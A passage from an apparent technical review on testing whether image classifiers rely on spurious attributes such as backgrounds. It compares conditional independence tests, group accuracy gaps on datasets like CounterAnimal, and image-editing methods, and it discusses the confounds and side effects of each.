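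The COCO results could have a similar explanation. Objects low in a photograph are often closer to the camera and therefore larger, so a network that responds only to size could appear to use vertical position.

The method's developers have narrowed their claim accordingly. The 2020 paper concluded that an attribute causes the prediction if the prediction depends on it once the class is known. Penzel and colleagues now say that the test detects whether the classifier uses information contained in the attribute, but cannot show that changing the attribute would change the prediction. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues found that the output of a classifier for cauliflower photographs depended on both the image's brightness and its recording date. The two attributes shared information,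 probably because both were related to the weather, so the classifier may have responded to only one of them.

Computer Vision Group Jena has since used image edits to study causal effects more directly. Its *Understanding Deep Learning* page lists a 2024 paper on facial symmetry that uses synthetic interventions, and Penzel and Denzler's property gradient also relies on edited images.

### Holding more than the class fixed

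If the tester has recorded which images contain reeds, they can fix the problem in the example by conditioning on reeds as well as class. Accuracy is then 95% on both backgrounds for waterbirds with reeds and 75% on both for waterbirds without reeds, so the test correctly shows that the classifier doesn't use water.

This works only for accompanying attributes that the tester has thought of and measured. Conditioning on too much can also hide real reliance. If the tester holds fixed the amount of blue in the lower half of the image, little information about water may be left to test. If the tester holds every pixel fixed, the output is fixed too, so the test can't find a link to any attribute.

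Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, offer a measure of how strong the remaining link is. Their conditional predictive impact (CPI) is the increase in a model's prediction error when synthetic values, called knockoffs, replace one of its inputs. A knockoff has the same statistical relationship to the other inputs as the original, but provides no further information about the outcome. For n test cases,

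CPI = (1/n) Σ [L(f, knockoff data) − L(f, original data)]

Here f is the model and L is its error on one case. Each case gives a pair of errors, so a paired t-test can be used to test whether the average increase is greater than zero. The same calculation gives a confidence interval. The model doesn't need to be retrained for each input.

Watson and Wright designed the CPI for models whose inputs are separate variables. To apply it to an image classifier, a tester could list each image's class and attributes in a table and train a second model to predict the classifier's output from them. In the reeds example, if this second model learns the true percentages and L is squared error, water has a CPI of 0.0072 when it is the only attribute in the table. Adding reeds to the table lowers the CPI of water to 0, and reeds have a CPI of 0.0128.

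The CPI measures the size of a conditional association. A positive CPI doesn't establish causal reliance, because an attribute missing from the table could explain the association. The CPI's units depend on the error measure L, so CPIs are comparable only if they use the same L.

### Why continuous features are harder to hold fixed

Conditioning on more attributes also creates a statistical problem if they are continuous, like brightness or the area of water in the image. A test may guarantee that it wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Shah and Peters prove that if the conditioning variable is continuous, any such test also rejects at most 5% of the time when there is a real dependence, so it detects dependence no better than rejecting at random one time in 20. The theorem holds for every sample size and error rate.

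He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example of why this happens. In it, d is the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number C, and two quantities each equal d plus separate random noise. The two quantities look strongly related to each other and unrelated to C, yet C fully explains the link between them. A tester would discover this only by knowing which digit to look at. For any real dependence, there is a hidden explanation of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it.

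The theorem doesn't apply when the tester conditions only on a class label with a few possible values. Many images share the same class, so the tester can run an ordinary independence test within each class and combine the results. Penzel and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for taking a vote among three tests, but they condition on class labels, for which valid tests exist. The vote still helps guard against errors in individual tests.

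Few images have exactly the same value of a continuous variable such as brightness, so the tester has to compare images with similar brightness and assume that the relationship changes smoothly. Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure makes this assumption easier to judge. It uses regression to predict both the attribute and the output from the conditioning variables, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is reliable in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size, and some milder conditions hold.

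He et al. trace the false positives of such tests to errors in these regressions. In one simulation, a kernel test wrongly found dependence 21% of the time when the regressions and the dependence involved the same conditioning variables, and 10% when they involved separate ones, compared with a common target of 5%. Tuning the test to detect dependence better can produce more false positives, because the tuning may pick up patterns in the regression errors.

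### Tests built on generative networks

Several newer tests use generative networks to condition on variables as complex as images. The network learns to generate plausible values of the attribute from the conditioning variables. If the true values are more closely related to the classifier's output than the generated ones are, the attribute carries information about the output beyond what the conditioning variables provide.

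Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting age from a photograph of a face with one region blacked out. Their test checks whether the hidden region would improve the average prediction, given the rest of the face. As they describe it, the test examines the data, so to study a particular classifier, a tester would replace the person's age with the classifier's output. Even then, the test could miss a classifier's reliance on the hidden region if the rest of the face made that region predictable.

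The method combines the generator with a second network that predicts the outcome. Neither has to be very accurate on its own, as long as the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. In simulations with a target false rejection rate of 5%, the test wrongly rejected independence 8.8% of the time with 200 cases, 7.0% with 400 and 5.4% with 800. An earlier test, from *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024), tolerates errors in a similar way but needs two generators.

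Other researchers have tried to improve the generator. *Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which is more stable to train than the adversarial networks in earlier tests. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) uses a related type of model and adds a check of how well the generated values fit the data. This check can expose a poor generator, but Shah and Peters' theorem still applies, so no check on a finite sample can guarantee a low rate of false positives for every distribution and still let the test detect real dependence.

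## Does a gap between natural images show reliance or only harder images?

Worst-group accuracy, the spurious gap and tests of conditional dependence all compare different photographs. If the conflicting photographs are harder for another reason, such as grass hiding part of the bird, all three can make the classifier appear to rely on the attribute when it doesn't.

### A classifier that ignores the background

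So far, the birds in the toy example have been equally clear on both backgrounds. Suppose instead that a second classifier ignores the background (b = 0) and is tested on photographs where the birds are clearer when the background is aligned. The bird's evidence has mean 2.0 on aligned images and 1.0 on conflicting ones, with standard deviation 1 in both. This classifier gets 97.7% of aligned images and 84.1% of conflicting images right, the same as the classifier that relies on the background.

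In each group, the total evidence has the same normal distribution for both classifiers, so accuracy and any other statistic calculated only from the class, the attribute and the output have the same expected value for both. Worst-group accuracy is 84.1% for both, and the within-class gap and the spurious gap from a perfect ranking are both 13.6 points. A test of conditional dependence rejects independence equally often for both. A clean edit does distinguish them, because swapping the backgrounds changes 13.6% of the first classifier's answers and none of the second's.

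Real classifiers can also lie between these extremes. Write m_a for the mean evidence from the bird on aligned images and m_c for the mean on conflicting ones. The gap then has two parts:

gap = [Φ(m_a + b) − Φ(m_a − b)] + [Φ(m_a − b) − Φ(m_c − b)]

The first bracket is the accuracy drop from editing the aligned images. The second is how much harder the conflicting images are than the aligned ones when both sets have conflicting backgrounds. All four classifiers below correctly classify 97.7% of aligned images and 84.1% of conflicting images.

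| Background's contribution, b | Mean bird evidence, aligned and conflicting | Accuracy drop from editing aligned images | Gap with all backgrounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 13.6 points |
| 0.25 | 1.75 and 1.25 | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 13.6 points | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 and 1.75 | 28.6 points | −6.6 points |

In the last row, the conflicting images have clearer birds, so the gap understates reliance. The gap can even be zero when the classifier relies on the attribute. With b = 0.5 and means of 1.0 and 2.0, accuracy is 93.3% in both groups, but editing the aligned images lowers accuracy on them by 24.2 points.

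### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on natural backgrounds. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs, labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The final test set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

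The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Wang and colleagues also tested 20 other CLIP models, whose accuracy fell by less, between 9.4 and 24.2 points. The smaller drops are partly to be expected, because they had chosen the groups on which the first model's accuracy dropped sharply.

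This way of choosing groups doesn't separate reliance from difficulty. If the photographs of vultures in trees were harder, trees would be chosen as the hard background even for a model that ignored backgrounds. The researchers removed photographs in which the animal was small or mostly hidden, which should have made the groups more similar. But the groups still differ in pose, since vultures in the sky usually have their wings spread, while those in trees are perched. The drops in other CLIP models don't separate reliance from difficulty either, since a harder photograph tends to be harder for every model.

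Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects against coloured backgrounds, where 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour. When they changed the pairing of class and colour, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one with ordinary supervised training. CLIP's training method therefore gives no more protection against background cues than supervised training does, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from backgrounds.

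### Removing the backgrounds

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding the backgrounds. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should disappear once the model can use only the animal. They used a segmentation network, HQES, to divide each photograph into objects. In one version, they painted everything outside the chosen object grey, cropped the image around that object and enlarged the result. In the other, they used AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that accepts a marked region to focus on but still receives the whole photograph.

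They also repeated both versions with masks from another network, FT-Dinosaur, and with a way of choosing the object that doesn't use the true label. The table gives the gap between easy and hard photographs in points.

| Method | Original photographs | HQES masks | HQES masks, chosen without the label | FT-Dinosaur masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey background and crop (CLIP) | 15.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
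| Marked region (AlphaCLIP) | 17.0 | 15.2 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

With HQES masks, the grey background removed 43% of the gap, but marking the region removed only 11%. The 11% figure probably underestimates the background's share, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. On Waterbirds, marking the region gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 96.0% for the grey background. The 43% figure may be too high, because cropping also makes small animals larger, so some of the 6.5-point reduction could come from removing differences in size.

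Masking is itself an edit and may have side effects. The result also depends on mask quality: the grey-background gap was 12.7 points with FT-Dinosaur masks and 8.5 with HQES masks. Even the remaining 8.5 points could partly reflect masks that include some background or cut off part of the animal.

A further concern is that Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose the object. They picked the region that gave the correct class the highest probability, which could be a patch of background associated with that class. In a check of 100 Waterbirds images, they picked background five times. Worst-group accuracy was 96.0% with these masks and 96.7% with the true outlines. On CounterAnimal, the gaps were similar when the region was chosen without the label, by taking the one on which five CLIP models were least uncertain. Using labels therefore doesn't explain why most of the gap remained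 in AlphaCLIP, or more than half of it in CLIP.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that factors other than the background may make the hard photographs about 8 to 10 points harder. The background's share of the gap also differs between models. Two CLIP models trained on carefully filtered data had gaps of about 10 and 6 points, and greying out the background barely changed them. Models can therefore rank differently by CounterAnimal gap than by reliance on backgrounds.

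CounterAnimal is still used to test for background bias. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) includes it in tests of methods that remove a concept from a model's internal representation of an image. But it uses only synthetic pairs to measure whether the removal worked, because natural photographs don't come in versions with and without the concept.

### Viewpoint, size and similar species

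Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the mistakes themselves. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted class name weakens. If the most important patches lie mainly in the background, they count the mistake as background-driven.

The CLIP model that Agarwal and colleagues tested misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones. Background-driven mistakes made up 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones. Across both groups, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. They conclude that viewpoint, size and similarity between species explain many of the mistakes that CounterAnimal attributes to backgrounds.

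Background-driven mistakes make up a similar share of errors in both groups, but the hard group has more errors, so these mistakes affect about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. That difference accounts for 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the groups, or about 10%, which is close to the 11% from AlphaCLIP. However, this estimate leaves out an important kind of reliance, because the method detects backgrounds that attract a wrong answer but not the absence of helpful ones. For example, a model might recognise a jaguar only against forest and call it a cheetah on grass. The most important patches could still be on the animal, in which case the method would miss the error.

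To separate these factors, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. They then changed the size, viewpoint, orientation, position or cropping of each result, producing 396,000 images. The new backgrounds alone lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points from the original photographs, although side effects of the edits may explain some of this drop. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

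Size and viewpoint also had large effects. The same CLIP model was 52.2% accurate on the images with new backgrounds, but only 25.0% when the object's size also changed and 26.1% when the viewpoint changed. Differences in size and viewpoint could easily produce a gap as large as CounterAnimal's. COVAR doesn't show that they did, because that depends on how much size and viewpoint differ between the easy and hard photographs.

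Changing the size also raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.6% to 33.9%, whereas changing the viewpoint barely changed it (16.8%). Difficulty and reliance can thus reinforce each other, because the background has more influence when the evidence from the bird is weaker. In the toy classifier with b = 0.5, switching the background lowers accuracy by 13.6 points when the bird's mean evidence is 1.5, but by 24.2 points when it is 1.0.

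### Classifiers that ignore the attribute but still have a gap

A gap can also come from reliance on something that accompanies the named attribute, such as the reeds near water. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues studied this with photographs of faces. They used an image-editing model to change features associated with a person's sex, such as facial hair and jawline, while trying to keep everything else the same. Five annotators rejected poor edits, leaving 230 images in the CelebA-CF test set and 144 in the LFW-CF test set. A majority of five other people judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF images.

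The classifiers predicted blond hair on CelebA and smiling on LFW. For each, Jung and colleagues measured the flip rate on the edited pairs and the larger of the two within-class gaps on the original test images. They also trained networks to respond the same way to a photograph and its edited copy. On CelebA, this consistency training lowered the flip rate from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. On LFW, the flip rate fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

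Their explanation is that photographs of women and men differ in other ways, such as hair length, which the edits leave alone. They prove a limit on the gap for a classifier that doesn't respond to the named attribute:

gap ≤ Σ P(c | y) × max |P(answer | c, g) − P(answer | c, g′)|

Here y is the true class, c is the visible features of the class, such as hair colour, and g and g′ are two versions of the accompanying attribute, such as short and long hair. The sum runs over all values of c. If hair length has no effect on the answers, the limit is zero. However, the formula uses the same distribution of c for women and men, so it assumes that hair colour is equally easy to recognise in both, which excludes the possibility that one group's images are harder.

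To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues also edited hair length. They trained a third network to match a standard network's average response to each photograph and its edited copy.

| Training on CelebA | Flip rate, sex edited | Flip rate, hair length edited | Within-class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Consistency | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Matching a standard network | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

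Consistency training made the classifier less sensitive to sex but more sensitive to hair length, which would explain why its gap remained. As with SPIRE's grey boxes, the low flip rate is weak evidence because the network was trained on edits from the same tool used in the test. A second experiment avoids this problem by using as attributes two kinds of image noise that the researchers could add exactly. Consistency training again lowered the flip rate, from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the gap rose from 27.5 to 33.2 points.

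The gap can also shrink much more than the flip rate. On LFW, a method designed to equalise the groups reduced the gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the flip rate only from 18.1% to 16.1%. The more relevant measure depends on the named attribute. Someone who counts hair length as part of "looking like a woman" would need to edit hair length too, and would then find more reliance.

### How many suspected cues survive an edit?

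*UNMASK* directly compares the two kinds of evidence, though for text classifiers. It screens cues by association, then has a language model rewrite texts to remove each cue while keeping the correct label. A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the label it usually goes with by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

| Task | Classifier | Cues tested with edits | Cues confirmed |
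|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Is a comment toxic? | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Is a comment toxic? | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |

For both the sentence pairs and the comments, all ten cues passed the screening on both classifiers, and the edits then confirmed 35 of the 40 combinations of cue, classifier and dataset. The edits often removed several cues at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue. When edits of toxic comments removed only one cue each, they confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT.

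None of the 13 cues in film reviews survived. These were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which go with the label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. Replacing them while keeping the opinion changed the predicted probability by less than 1 point on average. A strong association can therefore come from the meaning of the whole text, even when the classifier doesn't depend on the word itself.

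A failed confirmation is weaker evidence when there are few edited pairs. The cue that failed on both sentence-pair classifiers was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with its label of all ten cues, and removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, but there were only 27 edited pairs. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability by a similar 7.9 points, which 421 pairs were enough to confirm. *UNMASK* suggests that the classifiers ignore the first cue, but the data don't establish this.

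### Does the cause of a gap matter?

Defenders of group metrics can reply that a real gap is harmful whatever its cause. Someone who photographs polar bears on grass gets more wrong answers, whether because the classifier relies on snow or because the bear is harder to see. This is a good reason to report accuracy by group even when flip rates from edited images are available, because a classifier with a flip rate of zero may still fail often on one group.

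The right way to address the gap depends on its cause. If backgrounds are responsible, a developer can train on more polar bears without snow or remove the background before classification. In the toy example, replacing conflicting backgrounds with aligned ones raises accuracy from 84.1% to 97.7% for the classifier that relies on backgrounds. The replacement doesn't help the classifier that ignores them, which needs clearer photographs or better recognition of birds. The gap also doesn't show how much a classifier relies on a cue, since a classifier that ignores the cue can have the same 13.6-point gap.

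### Matching images on difficulty

One remedy is to compare only images of similar difficulty. A tester could sort the images by how large, sharp and unobstructed the animal is, compute the gap at each level d, and average the results with fixed weights w(d):

matched gap = Σ w(d) × [accuracy(aligned, d) − accuracy(conflicting, d)]

Human accuracy is another possible measure of difficulty. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) applied it to tests of whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. In an older set of images, people identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42%, so a network could appear to prefer shape because the textures were harder to recognise. In a new set, the figures were 99% and 87%, which reduced the difference from 36 to 12 points. Human accuracy is an imperfect guide, however, because a photograph that is easy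 for people may still be hard for a network.

The measure of difficulty must also exclude the effect of the background. If a tester matched images by the toy classifier's own score, the matched images would get the same answer, and the gap would vanish even if the classifier relied on the background. Judging difficulty from the animal alone avoids this. Matching also requires comparable images in both groups. If nearly all the flamingos photographed against the sky are flying and nearly all those in water are standing, matching cannot separate the effect of pose from the effect of background.

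### Assigning backgrounds at random

Random assignment, which Waterbirds probably uses, balances even unmeasured differences. Clear and unclear birds would then be equally common in both groups, so the expected gap for the classifier that ignores the background would be zero.

In a related design, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pairs each of 260 backgrounds with the same 918 object classes, so differences in accuracy between backgrounds can't come from differences in the classes used. The average accuracy of all 35 models fell steadily as the object and background became less related in meaning, although the effect was weak or reversed for some backgrounds. Both designs combine objects and backgrounds artificially, so they lose the main advantage of natural photographs.

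### Comparing with a reference model

If new images are impractical, a tester can train a reference model on data where the attribute and the class are unrelated, then run it on the same test images. Its gap estimates how much harder the conflicting images are:

adjusted gap = gap of the tested model − gap of the reference model

This works if the two models are equally good at recognising the object. Suppose the tested classifier ignores the background and has the usual gap of 13.6 points, because the bird's mean evidence is 2.0 on aligned images and 1.0 on conflicting ones. A reference model that also ignores the background but recognises birds better, with means of 3.0 and 2.0, has a gap of only 2.1 points. The adjusted gap would be 11.5 points, which we would wrongly attribute to reliance on the background.

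Wang and colleagues made such a comparison on CounterAnimal with 15 networks trained on ImageNet. These networks lost between 7.7 and 20.3 points on the hard photographs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely less than CLIP on the backgrounds in the test. They report that this also holds after adjusting for accuracy on the easy photographs, but their results for one design, ViT-B/16, show how much the adjustment can matter. The ImageNet version was 85.0% accurate on easy photographs and lost 10.0 points. The CLIP version trained on LAION2B lost 20.0 points, but it was only 73.2% accurate on easy photographs. Another CLIP version, trained on the filtered dataset DFN2B, matched the ImageNet version's 85.0% and lost 14.4 points, which reduces the difference from 10.0 points to 4.4.

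Even those 4.4 points are an imperfect estimate of CLIP's reliance. Many animals in ImageNet also appear against typical backgrounds, so the ImageNet network may use some of the same cues, and subtracting its gap would then also remove part of CLIP's reliance. A reference model trained on balanced data may still rely on the attribute too. In Jung and colleagues' experiment with image noise, adding or removing the noise changed 10.8% of predictions from a network trained on data balanced for that noise, compared with 21.4% for the standard network.

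## Do edits change only the named attribute?

Editing avoids comparing different photographs, but it measures causal reliance only if the edit changes nothing but the named attribute. Replacing the lake behind a duck with grass may also blur the duck's feet, change the light or leave a strip of water at the edge. A classifier can respond to any of these side effects.

### Three parts of a measured drop

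Write acc(A, S) for accuracy on a set of photographs. A is 1 if the attribute has changed and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the side effects are present and 0 if not. The originals give acc(0, 0) and the edited copies give acc(1, 1). The difference between them has three parts:

measured drop = attribute's effect + side effects' effect + interaction

attribute's effect = acc(0, 0) − acc(1, 0)

side effects' effect = acc(0, 0) − acc(0, 1)

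interaction = acc(1, 0) + acc(0, 1) − acc(0, 0) − acc(1, 1)

The attribute's effect is the one we want, but measuring acc(1, 0) would take a perfect edit.

An edit that damages the core evidence inflates the estimate of reliance. Suppose a classifier ignores the background (b = 0) and the bird's evidence has mean 2.0. An edit that lowers that mean to 1.0 reduces accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%. The whole drop of 13.6 points comes from damage to the bird, yet a perfect edit causes the same drop for the toy classifier that does use the background.

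When a classifier relies on the attribute, the damage can also make that reliance look larger. The table shows the toy classifier (m = 1.5, b = 0.5) on aligned images, with an edit that removes 0.5 of the bird's evidence.

| | Background unchanged | Background swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Bird intact | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Bird damaged | 93.3% | 69.1% |

The measured drop is 28.6 points, of which 13.6 are the attribute's effect, 4.4 are the damage and 10.6 are the interaction.

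Other flaws shrink the estimate. If the tool leaves the water in place in 40% of the photographs and does no damage, the toy classifier's drop shrinks from 13.6 to 8.2 points. If it erases the water without replacing it with land, the background contributes nothing instead of counting against the true class, and the drop is 4.4 points. An edit that accidentally sharpens the bird would also hide some of the reliance.

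### Noise and blank regions

Random noise is one of the simplest edits. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* adds it to chosen regions of an image, on the premise that noise in a region the network doesn't use won't affect its accuracy. But a large drop in accuracy, such as the 73.8 points a ResNet-50 lost on loggerhead turtles, may partly reflect a low tolerance for noise in general. A network that tolerates noise well could also rely heavily on the background yet lose little accuracy when noise is added there.

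To separate the two, the paper adds noise to the object and to its surroundings in turn. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noisy surroundings, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with a noisy object. Their average, ā, stands for the network's general tolerance of noise:

relative core sensitivity = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Suppose a noise-tolerant network has a core accuracy of 90% and a spurious accuracy of 80%, while a noise-sensitive one has 60% and 40%. The noise-tolerant network has a gap of 10 points out of a possible 30, so it scores 0.33. The noise-sensitive network has a larger gap, 20 points, but out of a possible 100, so it scores 0.20.

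Across 42 ImageNet models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers depend more on the surroundings. The turtle example alone would suggest the opposite, because a vision transformer lost only 30.8 points there. One class can differ from the average, but the contrast shows that comparing networks by raw drops is risky.

The revised test also corrects two faults in the original Salient ImageNet test. The original measured core accuracy only on images with a marked spurious region, and spurious accuracy only on images with a marked core region. In the enlarged dataset, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, those images would come from only 357 classes for core accuracy and 985 for spurious accuracy. The original test's core and spurious masks could also overlap, so noise meant for the background could damage the object. The revised test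 uses the same images for both measures, enlarges the object's mask, and treats everything outside it as surroundings. This protects the core evidence better, but the result no longer measures reliance on one named attribute.

Training on noisy surroundings raised a ResNet-50's core accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%. A method that penalised sensitivity to the surroundings, without using noise, raised it only to 54.4%. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from exposure to noise during training, although results from noise training varied widely between runs.

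Covering the attribute with a grey box, as SPIRE does, removes it more reliably. However, the box adds sharp edges and a patch of uniform colour, and it hides whatever else lies inside the rectangle. A network may also treat the blank area as evidence for or against a class (missingness bias). For example, a large grey rectangle might resemble a screen. Rubinstein and colleagues' grey CounterAnimal backgrounds carry the same risk.

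Placing a box of the same size over an irrelevant part of the photograph can measure some of this bias. The comparison is imperfect because a box in the middle of a picture may disturb the network more than one in a corner.

### Edits guided by text

Diffusion models can replace an attribute with something plausible instead of a blank. *LANCE*, by Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, automates such edits. One model writes a caption for the photograph, and a language model changes a single element of it, such as the background or an adjective. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption, in a way meant to keep everything else the same.

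Automatic filters discard caption edits that come too close to the class name. Another filter uses CLIP to compare the change in the image with the change in the caption, and keeps the edit only if the two changes point in similar directions.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four networks on 15 ImageNet classes in which models are known to rely heavily on context. They compared the LANCE edits with two other sets of images, one made by passing the photographs through the diffusion model with the caption unchanged and the other by replacing a random word in the caption.

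| Accuracy (%) | Original | Reconstructed, no edit | Random word replaced | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

Reconstruction barely changed accuracy, but it also disturbs a photograph much less than editing does. On FID, a measure of how far two sets of images differ, the reconstructed images scored 13.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. Some of that difference is the intended change, but the rest could be side effects that occur only when the caption changes. Prabhu and colleagues' conclusion that the image generation process didn't cause the drops is therefore too strong.

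The random-word edits are closer to real edits in this respect, with an FID of 51.6. CLIP lost 6.1 points on them, compared with 8.0 on the LANCE edits. However, a random word may name an attribute that the network uses, so subtracting these drops could also remove some real reliance.

Fifteen people also reviewed a sample of 50 edited images. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to it. Background edits had the lowest success rating, 3.3, partly because some altered the wrong region.

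The reviewers found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. One failed edit turned the typewriter in a photograph labelled "space bar" into a stapler. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but the failures could account for much of the accuracy drops in the table, which are only 4.2 to 8.0 points. If 5% of the images no longer show the labelled object, a network that was 80% accurate could lose about 4 points because its correct answers for those images would be marked wrong.

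Other edits changed people in ways the caption didn't ask for. Replacing "woman" with "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them more muscular. In photographs of seat belts, changing "car" to "bus" lowered a ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" by an average of 31 points, although the vehicle is barely visible. Prabhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier's reliance on vehicle type. Without an edit that redraws the scene but keeps the car, a poorly redrawn belt could also explain the drop.

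### Masks that protect part of the image

A generator can learn the same spurious pairing as the classifier under test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the two often appear together in X-rays. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that a text-guided edit meant to remove a pneumothorax could also remove the drain and reduce the image's contrast. Removing signs of COVID-19 also changed the letters that mark the left and right sides of the body.

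Their method uses two masks. The edit mask marks where the text instruction applies, and the keep mask marks what must stay the same. Each mask is 1 inside its region and 0 outside. At every step of the diffusion process, the method calculates

noise removed = edit mask × guided estimate + (1 − edit mask) × unguided estimate

new image = keep mask × original + (1 − keep mask) × edited image

The second formula uses the original with that step's level of noise added. Regions outside both masks can adjust to the edit, which avoids the sharp borders that can appear when a method edits inside a single mask and keeps everything else fixed.

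Pérez-García and colleagues reversed the usual test by editing X-rays to remove the pneumothorax but keep the drain. A classifier should change its answer after this edit if it uses the disease, but not if it uses only the drain. Editing produced 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in a real test set.

| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Pneumothorax removed, drain kept |
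|---|---|---|
| Trained where drains and pneumothorax usually occur together | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on other data, also to outline both | 93.7% | 81.7% |

If the edits had left clear signs of a pneumothorax, both classifiers should have kept detecting one. The 81.7% is therefore good evidence that most edits removed the disease. It is weaker evidence that the edits introduced no artefacts, because a classifier trained on other data might not respond to the same ones. The 17.9% can't be attributed to the drain alone, because the edited X-rays could contain other signs of a treated patient. Removing the drain as well would test whether it was responsible.

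The researchers also measured how much the edits damaged the anatomy. They added signs of fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs, then checked how well a network's outline of the lungs matched the true outline, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The score was 95.5 for the original X-rays, 93.9 after edits with masks and 80.1 after text-guided edits without them. Masks helped, but someone has to mark the regions, and masks work less well when the attribute and the core evidence overlap. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that no generative edit is guaranteed to avoid unwanted changes.

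### Editing in both directions

Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edited the spurious attribute itself, removing pacemakers from X-rays that showed them and adding them to X-rays that didn't. A separate classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, guides the diffusion model. The method builds its own mask by marking where the image being generated differs enough from the original, and restores the original everywhere else. They trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, to discourage the diffusion model from changing the disease along with the pacemaker.

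They then tested three classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. In their training sets, 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with the disease had a pacemaker, compared with 0%, 25% and 50% of those without the disease. The edits changed the output by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively, ignoring direction. In the 50% set, the pacemaker carried no information about the disease, so much of the 0.12 may come from side effects. By this measure, the classifier trained on the 75% set is hard to distinguish from the one trained on the 50% set.

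Keeping the sign of each change separates them better. Let r be the average fall in the output when the edit removes the attribute, and u the average fall when it adds the attribute. If the attribute raises the output by e, and side effects lower it by s in both directions, then

r = e + s and u = −e + s

so

e = (r − u) / 2 and s = (r + u) / 2

The table applies these formulas to Weng and colleagues' results for pacemakers and for a face classifier that predicts age, with smiling as the spurious attribute.

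| Task and attribute | Pairing in training | r, attribute removed | u, attribute added | e | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
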